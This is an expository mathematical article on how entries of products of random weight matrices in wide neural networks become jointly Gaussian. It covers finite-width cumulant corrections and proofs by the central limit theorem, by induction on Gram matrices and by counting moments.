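# Gaussian limits of products of random weight matrices in wide neural networks

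## What does it mean for the entries of a matrix product to become Gaussian?

Each layer of a neural network mainly multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are random before training starts. Multiplying several such matrices together gives another random matrix, whose entries have a complicated distribution. When the matrices are large, however, any fixed handful of these entries behaves approximately like independent draws from a Gaussian (normal) distribution. The usual explanation is the central limit theorem, which covers products of two matrices because each entry is then a sum of many independent terms. In products of three or more, the terms share weights and are not independent, so the theorem in its ordinary form does not apply.

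### Weight matrices and their scale

A layer takes in m numbers and outputs n numbers, each a weighted sum of the inputs. The n-by-m table of weights is the layer's weight matrix, and each sum is computed by one of the layer's units, or neurons. A network stacks such layers, usually applying a simple nonlinear function, the activation function, to each unit's sum before the next multiplication. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and the number of units in a hidden layer is its width. Below, every hidden layer has width n.

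Training adjusts the weights step by step from starting values, which have to be random. If every weight started at zero, all the units in a hidden layer would perform the same computation, and a wide layer would behave like a layer with one unit (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2021, *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*). Practitioners therefore use random initialisation, drawing each weight independently from a distribution with mean zero, most often a Gaussian.

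Dividing the variance of the random weights by the width n keeps the variance of the signal from growing with the width. A unit that follows a hidden layer adds up n terms, and the variances of uncorrelated terms add, so weights of variance 1 would multiply the variance of the signal by n at every layer. At width 1,000, three such layers would multiply it by a billion. In a network without activation functions, weights of variance C/n multiply it by C per layer instead. The variance then stays constant across layers only if C = 1. Over twenty layers, C = 2 multiplies it by about a million, and C = 1/2 divides it by about a million.

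The product is W_L...W_1, where the L matrices are independent and W_1 acts on the input first. The entries of W_1 have variance 1, and the entries of every later matrix have variance 1/n. Textbooks often divide the variance of W_1 by the number of inputs as well, which only rescales the whole product by a constant.

For two matrices, the entry in row i and column j of the product is

(W_2 W_1)_ij = sum over k = 1, ..., n of (W_2)_ik (W_1)_kj.

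With L matrices there are L−1 hidden layers. Choosing one hidden unit in each layer gives a path from input j to output i, and the entry is the sum, over all n^(L−1) paths, of the product of the weights along the path. Four matrices of width 100 give a million paths per entry. Each path contributes a term of variance 1/n^(L−1). The terms of two different paths are uncorrelated, because the paths differ in at least one hidden unit, and the weight leading into that unit on one path does not occur on the other. That weight has mean zero, so the product of the two terms also has mean zero. The variances therefore add, and every entry of the matrix product has variance exactly 1.

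### Where such products occur

The simplest case is a linear network, which has no activation functions and only multiplies its input by W_L...W_1. It can represent only the functions that a single matrix can, but theorists use it as a model they can solve exactly. Its behaviour at initialisation differs from that of a single matrix. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* points out that, at finite width, the entries of the product are non-Gaussian even when the entries of each factor are Gaussian.

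Products also appear in the derivative of a network with respect to its input, by the chain rule. With the activation function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, the derivative is a product of the weight matrices with diagonal matrices of zeros and ones between them, marking which units are on. Whether a unit is on depends on the weights, but Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for symmetric weight distributions the singular values of the product, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions, have the same distribution as if an independent fair coin had switched each unit on or off. The product matters in practice because training relies on derivatives, and multiplying many matrices can make them explode or vanish.

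Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain shorter products. An attention head scores how relevant one position in a text is to another by multiplying one position's vector by the query matrix and the other's by the key matrix, then taking the inner product of the results. The score depends on the two matrices only through the product of one's transpose with the other. Similarly, the product of the value and output matrices determines what the head copies between positions. The inner dimension of both products is often only 64 or 128, while the vectors may have thousands of components.

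The study of random matrix products predates neural networks. Li and Woodruff (2021), in *The Product of Gaussian Matrices is Close to Gaussian*, mention applications in dynamical systems, quantum transport, and wireless communication, where a signal crosses several scattering environments in a row and each contributes one random matrix.

### The central limit theorem

Let X_1, ..., X_n be independent random numbers with the same distribution, mean zero and finite variance σ². As n grows, the normalised sum

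(X_1 + ... + X_n)/√n

converges in distribution to a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ². This means that for every threshold t, the probability that the sum falls below t approaches the corresponding Gaussian probability. Nothing about the original distribution survives in the limit except its variance. Coin flips and uniform draws lead to the same bell curve, a phenomenon that goes by the name of universality.

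Studying several entries of a matrix product at once requires the vector version of the central limit theorem, in which each X_k is a random vector with a fixed number of components. The components of one vector may depend on each other in any way, as long as different vectors are independent and the variances are finite. The normalised sum then converges to a jointly Gaussian vector with the same covariance matrix as each X_k.

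Without finite variance, a few enormous terms can dominate the sum, and the limit, if there is one, need not be Gaussian. A failure of independence is easier to miss, because uncorrelated terms can look independent. Suppose X_k = R G_k, where the G_k are independent standard Gaussians (mean zero, variance 1) and R is a random number, independent of the G_k, that all the terms share. These terms are uncorrelated, but their normalised sum is R times a standard Gaussian, however large n is. Unless R² is constant, this sum is not Gaussian but a Gaussian mixture, meaning that it is Gaussian for each fixed value of R. A shared random scale of this kind is what makes products of random matrices non-Gaussian at finite width.

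### Jointly Gaussian, uncorrelated, independent

Several random variables are jointly Gaussian when every weighted sum of them is Gaussian. This is a stronger condition than each variable being Gaussian on its own, and it implies that if the variables are uncorrelated, they are independent.

Gaussian variables with zero covariance are guaranteed to be independent only if they are jointly Gaussian. For example, let X be a standard Gaussian, let S be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of X, and let Y = SX. Then Y is also a standard Gaussian, and the covariance of X and Y is zero because the sign averages out. But X and Y always have the same absolute value, so they are not independent. They are not jointly Gaussian either, because X + Y equals zero with probability 1/2, which is impossible for a Gaussian with positive variance.

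The same is true, in a milder form, of the entries of a matrix product. Any two of them are uncorrelated at every width, by the same argument about paths: two different entries have no path in common, so some mean-zero weight always appears only once. They are still dependent, and Li and Woodruff explain why for the product of two Gaussian matrices. If one entry in a row of the product has a large absolute value, the corresponding row of the left-hand matrix probably has a large norm, so the other entries in that row of the product are more likely to be large too.

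Two outputs of a wide random network with one hidden layer both depend on that layer, and they become independent only in the limit of infinite width. Radford Neal wrote in his thesis that they are independent because the weights leading into them are, an easy mistake that Hanin (2023) corrects in a footnote to *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*.

### Measuring the departure from a Gaussian

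Cumulants are combinations of moments (averages of products of the variables) that vanish for a Gaussian from third order on. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the covariance. Writing E for the average, the fourth cumulant of mean-zero variables a, b, c and d is

E[abcd] − E[ab]E[cd] − E[ac]E[bd] − E[ad]E[bc].

For mean-zero jointly Gaussian variables, E[abcd] = E[ab]E[cd] + E[ac]E[bd] + E[ad]E[bc], so their fourth cumulant is zero. In general, a moment is the sum, over all ways of splitting its variables into groups, of the product of the groups' cumulants. Solving these equations one order at a time gives the cumulants. For the pair X and Y = SX above, the fourth cumulant of (X, X, Y, Y) is E[X⁴] − 1 = 3 − 1 = 2, which reveals a dependence that the covariance does not.

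When all four variables are the same variable z, dividing the fourth cumulant by the squared variance gives the excess kurtosis, E[z⁴]/E[z²]² − 3. A positive value usually indicates heavier tails than a Gaussian's, with more frequent extreme values. A fair ±1 coin has excess kurtosis −2. The product of two independent standard Gaussians has fourth moment 3 × 3 = 9 and so excess kurtosis 6. An entry of W_2 W_1 at width one is such a product, because the sum that defines the entry has only one term.

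A quick argument with cumulants also shows why the central limit theorem holds when all moments are finite. The cumulants of n independent terms add, and dividing the sum by √n divides its k-th cumulant by n^(k/2). If each term has k-th cumulant κ_k, the normalised sum has k-th cumulant κ_k n^(1−k/2). The variance does not change with n, the third cumulant shrinks like 1/√n, the fourth shrinks like 1/n, and higher cumulants shrink faster.

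The total variation distance δ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when some event has probability 1 under one and probability 0 under the other. If someone picks one of the two distributions by a fair coin toss and shows you one sample from it, your best guess about which one they picked is right with probability (1 + δ)/2.

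*Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* (Nica and Ortmann, 2026) gives the rates for the ordinary central limit theorem in this measure. For terms with a bounded probability density and enough finite moments, the distance to the Gaussian is of order 1/√n. This improves to 1/n when the terms are symmetric about zero, because their third cumulant is then zero.

The density assumption matters because convergence in total variation is stronger than convergence in distribution. For example, the normalised sum of n coin flips converges in distribution to a Gaussian but takes only n + 1 values. The set of those values has probability 1 under the sum's distribution and 0 under the Gaussian, so the total variation distance is 1 for every n. Results about total variation therefore tend to assume Gaussian weights, while results about convergence in distribution cover many more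 weight distributions.

### The claim

Suppose the matrices W_1, ..., W_L are independent, where L is fixed and at least two. Each has independent entries that are rescaled copies of one distribution with mean zero and finite moments, with the variances given above. For any fixed, finite set of positions in the product W_L...W_1, the entries at those positions converge jointly in distribution to independent standard Gaussians as the width n goes to infinity.

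This is a special case of the theorem in Hanin's paper, which covers networks with activation functions and biases (constants that a layer adds to its units). Hanin fixes the input size, output size and depth, sends all the hidden widths to infinity, and proves that the outputs, as random functions of the input, converge to independent Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Without activation functions and biases, the output for the input with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere is column j of the matrix product, up to the constant factor from the scaling of W_1. Different columns are uncorrelated, so they are independent in the jointly Gaussian limit. For Gaussian weights the convergence also holds in total variation, and Nica and Ortmann give an error of order 1/n for a fixed number of units at a fixed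 depth.

The answer depends on three conditions. First, the number of entries considered must stay fixed as n grows. Li and Woodruff compare an entire p-by-q product with a Gaussian matrix, and their guarantee needs inner dimensions that are large relative to pq, the number of entries. Second, the number of factors must stay fixed. For an input of length 1, Hanin and Nica study the logarithm of the output's squared length, suitably normalised. This logarithm tends to zero if the widths go to infinity at fixed depth, and it diverges if the depth goes to infinity at fixed width. Third, the probabilities refer to the random draw of the weights. Once the weights are drawn, the product is a fixed matrix, and how its outputs vary between inputs is a separate question.

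## Why do the entries become jointly Gaussian when two matrices are multiplied?

For two matrices, the vector central limit theorem proves the claim directly. To keep powers of n out of the way, write a_ik = √n (W_2)_ik and b_kj = (W_1)_kj. All these numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the entry of the product in row i and column j is

X_ij = (a_i1 b_1j + a_i2 b_2j + ... + a_in b_nj)/√n.

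### The proof

Pick any finite set of positions in the product and keep it fixed while n grows. For each hidden unit k, collect the terms that this unit contributes to the chosen entries into one vector, T_k. If the chosen entries are the top left two-by-two block, for example,

T_k = (a_1k b_k1, a_1k b_k2, a_2k b_k1, a_2k b_k2).

The vector of chosen entries is then (T_1 + ... + T_n)/√n. The vector central limit theorem covers this sum if T_1, ..., T_n are independent and identically distributed.

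They are. T_k depends only on column k of W_2 and row k of W_1, and no other vector in the sum uses those weights. The vectors also have the same distribution, because all the weights within a matrix do. Each component of T_k has mean zero, and the covariance between the components for positions (i, j) and (i', j') is

E[a_ik b_kj a_i'k b_kj'] = E[a_ik a_i'k] E[b_kj b_kj'].

The first factor on the right is 1 if the rows i and i' are the same and 0 otherwise, and the second factor is 1 if the columns are the same and 0 otherwise. The covariance is therefore 1 for a position with itself and 0 for two different positions, so the covariance matrix of T_k is the identity. By the theorem, the chosen entries converge to a jointly Gaussian vector with the same covariance matrix. Its components are independent standard Gaussians because they are uncorrelated.

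The components of a single T_k can be strongly dependent. In the two-by-two example, the first component times the fourth always equals the second times the third. If the weights are fair ±1 coin flips, any three of the four components are independent coin flips, and together they determine the fourth. The four sums still become independent in the limit, because the limiting distribution depends on T_k only through its covariance matrix.

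*Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) gives this argument for networks with one hidden layer, the case that Neal had studied. The paper stacks all the outputs for two inputs into one vector and writes it as a sum of independent, identically distributed vectors, one per hidden unit. This argument becomes the proof above if we drop the activation function and biases and use inputs with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) reviews the same argument before turning to deeper networks.

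### Why the scalar theorem is not enough

Applying the ordinary central limit theorem to each entry separately shows that each entry is Gaussian in the limit. This does not prove that the entries are jointly Gaussian, even though they are uncorrelated.

The gap is real even for sums of many terms. Take independent standard Gaussians g_1, ..., g_n and a single fair coin flip S = ±1, and let

X = (g_1 + ... + g_n)/√n and Y = (S g_1 + ... + S g_n)/√n.

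Flipping the signs of all the g_k does not change their joint distribution, so the terms of Y, taken by themselves, are also independent standard Gaussians. The scalar theorem applies to X and Y separately. But Y = SX at every n, so (X, Y) is the pair from the previous section that is uncorrelated, dependent and not jointly Gaussian. The vector theorem does not apply because the pairs (g_k, S g_k) all contain the same S. This cannot happen in the product of two matrices, because no weight occurs in two different vectors T_k.

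The scalar central limit theorem is enough to prove joint convergence if one applies it to every weighted sum of entries, not just to each entry. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a random vector converges in distribution to a given limit exactly when every fixed weighted sum of its components converges in distribution to the same weighted sum of the limit's components. For the first two entries in the top row and fixed numbers c and d, the weighted sum cX_11 + dX_12 equals 1/√n times the sum over k of a_1k (c b_k1 + d b_k2). These terms are independent over k and have variance c² + d², so the weighted sum converges to a Gaussian with that variance, which is also the distribution of the same weighted sum of two independent standard Gaussians.

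### What remains at finite width

Two entries that differ in both row and column, such as X_11 and X_22, share no weights, so they are exactly independent at every width. Two entries in the same row share the n weights in a row of W_2, and two entries in the same column share the n weights in a column of W_1.

Fourth cumulants measure the dependence that these shared weights cause. (With Gaussian weights, the third cumulants are zero by symmetry.) The entries together form a vector that is a normalised sum of the independent vectors T_k, so their fourth cumulants are 1/n times those of a single T_k. We therefore need to consider only one hidden unit. Dropping the index k, we write its contribution to entry (i, j) as a_i b_j.

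The average of a product of four standard Gaussian weights, each either identical to or independent of the others, is the number of ways to split the four factors into two pairs of identical weights. For four chosen entries, the average of the product of their terms is therefore the number of such pairings of the a's times the number for the b's. The fourth cumulant subtracts three products of covariances, which together count the cases where the a's and the b's are paired in the same way. Subtracting them leaves the number of ways to choose a pairing of the a's and a different pairing of the b's.

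In the fourth moment of a single entry, all four a's are the same weight, so they can be paired in three ways, and so can the four b's. Of the nine combinations, three pair the a's and b's in the same way. The other six give the entry an excess kurtosis of 6/n, which is positive because a term is unusually large when both of its weights are unusually large.

For two entries in the same row, each taken twice, the a's are again all the same weight and have three pairings, but the b's are two copies each of two different weights and have only one. One of the three combinations pairs the a's and b's identically and is excluded, so the count is 2 and the cumulant is 2/n. Because the entries are uncorrelated, this cumulant equals the covariance between their squares. The entries are dependent because they share a row of W_2, whose length is random. The same is true of two entries in the same column,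 except that the shared weights come from W_1.

For four entries at the corners of a rectangle, such as X_11, X_12, X_21 and X_22, no weight appears in all four. The only pairing of the a's groups the corners by row, and the only pairing of the b's groups them by column. These pairings differ, so the count is 1 and the joint fourth cumulant is 1/n. Li and Woodruff describe the mechanism. If X_11, X_12 and X_21 are all large, the first two rows of the left-hand matrix probably point in similar directions, since both line up with the first column of the right-hand matrix. The first row also lines up with the second column, so the second row is more likely to line up with it too, making X_22 more likely to be large. The effect is small for one rectangle, but a large block of the product contains very many rectangles.

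The exact solution that Nica and Ortmann derive for linear networks gives the same three values when there is one hidden layer. In numbers:

| Quantity, for Gaussian weights | Formula | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis of one entry | 6/n | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| Covariance of the squares of two entries in a row or column | 2/n | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Correlation of those squares | 1/(n + 3) | 0.077 | 0.0097 | 0.0010 |
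| Joint fourth cumulant of four corners of a rectangle | 1/n | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The number of independent draws of one entry needed to detect its heavier tails grows roughly with the square of the width n. The standard error of the excess kurtosis in N nearly Gaussian draws is about √(24/N), so an excess kurtosis of 6/n is two standard errors from zero when N is about 8n²/3. That is roughly 270 draws at width 10, 27,000 at width 100 and 2.7 million at width 1,000.

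The dependence between two entries is strongest, in relative terms, when both are extreme. Nica and Ortmann approximate the joint density of two outputs for the same input, divided by the product of their separate densities. With one hidden layer, their approximation is

1 + (x² − 1)(y² − 1)/(2n).

At width 1,000, the two outputs are both near 3 about 3 per cent more often than if they were independent, and both near 0 only 0.05 per cent more often.

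The values 6/n and 2/n assume Gaussian weights. If the weights in both matrices are ±1 with equal probability, these values become −2/n and 0. The rectangle's value remains 1/n because each weight in it occurs exactly twice, so only the variance of the weights matters.

### Fixing one matrix first

A different proof starts by fixing W_1 and letting only W_2 be random. If the weights in W_2 are Gaussian, X_ij is then a sum of independent Gaussians with fixed coefficients, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width, with variance

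V_j = (b_1j² + ... + b_nj²)/n.

The variance V_j is the squared length of column j of W_1, divided by n. Since W_1 is random, V_j is random too, and the entry is a Gaussian mixture, distributed as √V_j times an independent standard Gaussian. V_j is the average of n independent terms with mean 1, so it tends to 1 by the law of large numbers. The entry therefore tends to a standard Gaussian.

Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, use the name conditionally Gaussian for any random vector that becomes Gaussian, with mean zero, once some other random quantities are fixed. Its covariance matrix may depend on those quantities, so it is random too. For several entries of the product, this covariance matrix contains more than the variances V_j. With W_1 fixed, different rows of the product are independent, but two entries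 in the same row, in columns j and j', have covariance

R_jj' = (b_1j b_1j' + ... + b_nj b_nj')/n.

This is an average of independent terms with mean zero, so it tends to 0. Any weighted sum of the chosen entries is then Gaussian with a random variance that tends to the sum of the squared coefficients. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the entries converge jointly to independent standard Gaussians.

The random V_j and R_jj' explain the cumulants from the previous subsection. If W_1 is also Gaussian, nV_j is a sum of n squared standard Gaussians, so V_j has mean 1 and variance 2/n. The fourth moment of an entry is 3E[V_j²] = 3(1 + 2/n), which gives the excess kurtosis 6/n. Two entries in the same column share the same V_j, so the covariance of their squares is the variance of V_j, or 2/n. Two entries in the same row have different, independent variances, but their covariance R_jj' is random, and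 the covariance of their squares is 2E[R_jj'²], which is also 2/n. For a rectangle, the average product of the four corners is E[R_jj'²] = 1/n. Fixing W_2 instead of W_1 would swap the roles of rows and columns.

The standard deviation of V is √(2/n), or about 0.45 at width 10, 0.14 at width 100 and 0.045 at width 1,000. These fluctuations have a smaller effect on how far an entry is from Gaussian, because values of V above 1 widen the entry's distribution and values below 1 narrow it. Since V averages exactly 1, the two effects cancel to first order, and the remaining deviation from a Gaussian is proportional to the variance of V.

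Celli and Peccati make this argument precise for any conditionally Gaussian vector. They bound its total variation distance from a Gaussian by the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to the size of the difference between the average of the vector's random covariance matrix and the Gaussian's covariance matrix. The second is proportional to the fourth root of the average eighth power of the random covariance matrix's deviation from the Gaussian's. For the product of two Gaussian matrices, the first term is zero because the average covariance matrix and the Gaussian's are both the identity. The deviations are of order 1/√n, so their average eighth power is of order 1/n⁴ and the second term is of order 1/n. Celli and Peccati combine this bound with an earlier lower bound to show that the distance cannot shrink faster than 1/n.

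For two Gaussian factors, the distribution at finite width is also known exactly. Mattei (2017), in *Multiplying a Gaussian Matrix by a Gaussian Vector*, proves that such a product has the distribution of a Gaussian vector times the square root of an independent gamma variable. A column of W_2 W_1 is a product of this kind, and in the present scaling the random variance V is 2/n times a gamma variable with shape parameter n/2. From Mattei's formula, the characteristic function of an entry, E[e^(itX)], which determines its distribution, is

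(1 + t²/n)^(−n/2).

As n grows, this converges to e^(−t²/2), the characteristic function of a standard Gaussian.

At width 2 the formula gives a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak at zero. Its excess kurtosis is 3, which matches 6/n. Mattei traces this case to Wishart and Bartlett in 1932. At every finite width, the extreme tails of an entry decay only exponentially, roughly like e^(−√n|x|), but this decay begins beyond about √n standard deviations, where very little probability remains.

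High moments pick up these tails. A calculation in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* shows that one hidden layer multiplies the Gaussian value of the 2m-th moment by

(1 + 2/n)(1 + 4/n)...(1 + (2m − 2)/n),

which is the average of V^m. At width 100, the fourth moment is 2 per cent above the Gaussian value and the sixth is 6 per cent above it, but the twentieth is 2.3 times as large. An entry can therefore be very close to Gaussian in total variation and still have some moments that are far off.

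### What each proof assumes

The proof from the vector central limit theorem works for any weights with mean zero and the given finite variances, Gaussian or not, and the two matrices may have different distributions. For weights this general, it proves only convergence in distribution. For example, if all the weights are random signs, an entry is a normalised sum of n random signs. This sum takes only finitely many values, so its total variation distance from a Gaussian is 1 at every width.

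Fixing W_1 first requires Gaussian weights in W_2, but the conditions on W_1 are much weaker. The columns of W_1 need squared lengths close to n, and the inner products between different columns must be small compared with n. W_1 does not have to be random. If its columns are exactly orthogonal and have squared length exactly n, the entries of the product are exactly independent standard Gaussians. When both conditions hold approximately, the entries converge jointly to this distribution in total variation, even if the weights in W_1 are coin flips.

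Controlling the lengths of the columns of W_1 is not enough to make the entries of the product jointly Gaussian. If W_1 consists of random signs, every V_j equals 1, so each entry of the product is exactly standard Gaussian at every width. But at width 1, two entries in the same row are equal up to a random sign, like the earlier pair X and SX. At width 2, they are equal up to sign with probability 1/2 and otherwise behave like independent Gaussians. They become jointly Gaussian only as the inner products between the columns, divided by n, tend to zero.

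This second proof uses the independence of the rows of W_1 only to show that V_j tends to 1 and R_jj' tends to 0. With a third matrix, W_2 W_1 replaces W_1. The rows of W_2 W_1 are not independent, so these two limits need another argument.

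## Why is the argument harder for three or more matrices, and how is it repaired?

The rows of W_2 W_1 are dependent because they all share the weights of W_1. Paths also share weights, so the more obvious approach for three matrices, applying the central limit theorem to the sum over paths, fails.

### The paths share weights

Take one entry of W_3 W_2 W_1, in row i and column j, and rescale its weights to variance 1: write a_k for √n (W_3)_ik, c_kl for √n (W_2)_kl and b_l for (W_1)_lj. The entry is

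X = (sum over k, l = 1, ..., n of a_k c_kl b_l)/n.

This is a sum of n² terms, one per path, divided by the square root of their number, as in the central limit theorem. Each term has mean 0 and variance 1, and different terms are uncorrelated. They are not independent, however, because all n paths through unit k of the second hidden layer contain a_k, and all n paths through unit l of the first contain b_l. An unusually large a_k therefore makes n terms large at once. For Gaussian weights, the squares of two terms that share a weight have covariance E[a_k⁴] − 1 = 2.

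In a product of four matrices at width 100, each entry is a sum of a million terms but depends on only 20,200 weights, so the terms cannot behave like independent draws.

The sharing makes an entry's excess kurtosis much larger than it would be if the terms were independent. At width 100, an entry of a three-factor product is a sum of 10,000 terms, one per path. Each term is a product of three independent standard Gaussians, with fourth moment 27 and excess kurtosis 24. If the terms were independent, the entry would have excess kurtosis 24/10,000 = 0.0024. The true value, from the exact solution of Nica and Ortmann, is 3[(1 + 2/n)² − 1], or about 0.12, which is about fifty times as large.

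Pairs of paths that share a weight account for the difference. Each ordered pair of different paths adds three times the covariance of their squares to the fourth cumulant of the sum. Every path shares a weight with 2(n − 1) others, so there are 2n²(n − 1) such pairs, and each adds 3 × 2 = 6. Dividing their total by n⁴ gives 12(n − 1)/n², which is 0.1188 at width 100. The fourth cumulants of the individual terms add the remaining 0.0024. The pairs that share a weight therefore produce 98 per cent of the excess kurtosis, although each path shares a weight with only 2 per cent of the others.

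Adding factors multiplies the paths but makes the entry less Gaussian. At width 100:

| Number of factors | Paths per entry | Excess kurtosis if the paths were independent | Actual excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.0024 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 0.000078 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 100,000,000 | 0.0000024 | 0.25 |

The number of paths is therefore the wrong sample size. The 10,000 paths of the three-factor product give the same excess kurtosis as 198 independent terms of the same kind, about twice the width. For example, if the first hidden layer has one unit and the second has a million, there are a million paths, but they all contain the same weight of W_1, and the entry is close to that weight times an independent Gaussian.

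Lee and colleagues give the usual reason for the Gaussian limit in their introduction: each output of a deep network "will be a sum of i.i.d. terms" (independent and identically distributed). The terms are i.i.d. only once the earlier widths are infinite, so their main proof sends the widths to infinity one at a time.

### A fixed handful of hidden units is not enough

Grouping the paths by the last hidden unit they pass through gives a more promising sum:

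X = (a_1 z_1 + ... + a_n z_n)/√n,

where z_k is the entry of W_2 W_1 in row k and column j. There are now n terms instead of n². By the result for two matrices, any fixed handful of the z_k are close to independent Gaussians, and it is tempting to apply the central limit theorem again as if all of them were.

The problem is that X sums all n of the z_k, and n grows. Suppose that the first √n of them were independent standard Gaussians, and that the rest were independent Gaussians all multiplied by the same random number S. For large enough n, any fixed set of positions would fall among the first √n, so the z_k there would be exactly Gaussian. But almost all the terms of X would include the factor S, so X would converge to a Gaussian mixture.

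Matthews and colleagues raise the same problem about an earlier lemma by Hazan and Jaakkola. According to the lemma, if the inputs to a layer are exactly Gaussian and independent across units, the outputs become Gaussian as the layer widens. At finite width the inputs are only approximately Gaussian, and the lemma does not rule out that how fast they approach the limit affects the next layer. A proof has to control all n hidden units together.

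### Repair by induction

The two-matrix proof that fixed W_1 needed only that the columns of W_1 be nearly orthogonal, with squared lengths close to n. Assuming Gaussian weights in W_2, ..., W_L, the induction shows that multiplying by each further matrix preserves this property.

Write P_m = W_m...W_1 for the product of the first m factors, and choose finitely many columns. The Gram matrix G_m is the table of inner products of these columns of P_m, divided by n:

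(G_m)_jj' = ((P_m)_1j (P_m)_1j' + ... + (P_m)_nj (P_m)_nj')/n.

The diagonal entries of G_(L−1) are the random variances V_j of the previous section, and its off-diagonal entries are the R_jj'. We want to show that G_(L−1) tends to the identity matrix.

1. The rows of P_1 = W_1 are independent, so G_1 is an average of n independent terms. By the law of large numbers, it tends to its mean, the identity.

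2. Now fix P_m and multiply by the next factor. Each row of P_(m+1) is a weighted sum of the rows of P_m with fresh Gaussian weights. Given P_m, the rows of P_(m+1) are therefore independent and exactly jointly Gaussian, and each has covariance matrix G_m.

3. Given P_m, the new Gram matrix G_(m+1) is again an average of n independent terms. Its mean is G_m, and the variance of its entry (j, j') is [(G_m)_jj (G_m)_j'j' + (G_m)_jj'²]/n. If G_m is close to the identity, G_(m+1) differs from it by an amount of order 1/√n. Going from G_1 to G_(L−1) takes L − 2 such steps, and L is fixed, so the total change tends to zero.

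4. Finally, fix P_(L−1) and multiply by W_L. As with two matrices, any weighted sum of the chosen entries is then Gaussian with a random variance S that tends to the sum of the squared coefficients. The characteristic function of the weighted sum is the average of e^(−t²S/2), a number between 0 and 1, so it converges to that of a Gaussian with the limiting variance. The entries therefore converge jointly to independent standard Gaussians.

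The rows of P_m are dependent only because they share the random matrix G_(m−1), which converges to a fixed matrix as the widths grow. Lee and colleagues explain in an appendix that, with Gaussian weights, each Gram matrix depends on the earlier layers only through the Gram matrix before it. This holds exactly at finite width. Hanin uses the same induction for networks with activation functions, where the law of large numbers is harder to prove.

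As with two matrices, the conclusion also holds in total variation, and W_1 need not be Gaussian.

For a single entry, the induction can be solved exactly. Multiplying a fixed vector by a Gaussian matrix with entries of variance 1/n scales the vector's squared length by the average of the squares of n independent standard Gaussians, whatever the vector's direction. Hanin and Nica point out that if W_1 is also Gaussian, V is a product of L − 1 independent such averages, one per hidden layer. Each has mean 1 and mean square 1 + 2/n, so E[V²] = (1 + 2/n)^(L−1). The entry's fourth moment is 3E[V²], so its excess kurtosis is 3[(1 + 2/n)^(L−1) − 1]. At width 100, the standard deviation of V is 0.14 with two factors and 0.20 with three.

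The third matrix also makes entries that differ in both row and column, such as X_11 and X_22, dependent, because both now involve all of W_2. Their squares have a covariance of 2/n² by the formulas of Nica and Ortmann. At width 100 this is 0.0002, compared with about 0.04 for the squares of two entries in the same row or column.

### A central limit theorem for dependent terms

One can also keep the sum over the last hidden layer and use a central limit theorem that does not require independence. The terms a_k z_k are exchangeable, meaning reordering them does not change their joint distribution. This rules out the example in which the first √n units behaved differently from the rest.

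Matthews and colleagues adapt a theorem for exchangeable sequences that Blum, Chernoff, Rosenblatt and Teicher published in 1958. Let Y_1, Y_2, ... be exchangeable with mean 0 and variance 1, where their joint distribution may change with n. The sum of the first n, divided by √n, converges to a standard Gaussian if

- different terms are uncorrelated,
- E[Y_1² Y_2²] tends to 1, and
- the average of |Y_1|³ grows more slowly than √n.

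The condition on the squares replaces the independence assumption of the ordinary theorem. It rules out the earlier example, in which the terms R G_k are uncorrelated but share a random scale R. If E[R²] = 1, then E[Y_1² Y_2²] = E[R⁴], which equals 1 only when R² is constant. For a product of L Gaussian matrices, E[Y_1² Y_2²] is (1 + 2/n)^(L−2), which tends to 1.

Also because the terms are exchangeable, a condition on two of them can control a sum of n. The variance of an average of n exchangeable variables is 1/n times the variance of one of them, plus (1 − 1/n) times the covariance of two. If the variance stays bounded and the covariance vanishes as n grows, the average converges to its mean. Hanin uses this identity to prove his law of large numbers.

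The 1958 theorem concerns infinite sequences, but a hidden layer has only n units. Matthews and colleagues therefore add infinitely many extra units to each layer without connecting them to the next layer, so the network's output doesn't change.

### Repair by moments

The sum over paths is still useful if one counts the combinations of paths that matter. For any r entries of the matrix product, with repeats allowed, the average of the product of those entries is a sum over all ways of picking one path for each entry. Each choice of r paths contributes the average of the product of all the weights along them. The weights are independent and have mean zero, so this contribution is zero whenever some weight occurs exactly once.

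In the remaining choices, at least two paths pass through every hidden unit that any path visits. The r paths therefore visit at most r/2 different units in each hidden layer, so each hidden layer contributes a factor of at most order n^(r/2) to the number of choices. Each of the matrices W_2, ..., W_L contributes r weights of size about 1/√n, which gives a factor of n^(−r/2) per hidden layer. These powers cancel only if the paths visit exactly r/2 units in every hidden layer, with two paths through each. The total contribution of all other choices vanishes as n grows.

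If two paths meet in a unit that no other path visits, they must share both the weight into that unit and the weight out of it, because otherwise some weight would occur only once. The two paths therefore coincide from input to output and belong to the same entry of the product. Every weight on them occurs exactly twice, so only its variance matters. In the limit, the average of the product of the r entries is the number of ways to split them into pairs of identical entries.

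The joint distribution of independent standard Gaussians is the only one with these moments, so convergence of all the moments implies joint convergence in distribution. The argument works for any independent weights with mean zero, the right variances and finite moments, even if they are not Gaussian.

The fourth moment of one entry of a three-factor product, for example, involves four paths from the same input to the same output. With Gaussian weights, the average again counts pairings of identical weights. We choose one of the three pairings of the four paths separately in each matrix, which gives 27 combinations, and count the choices of hidden units that each combination allows.

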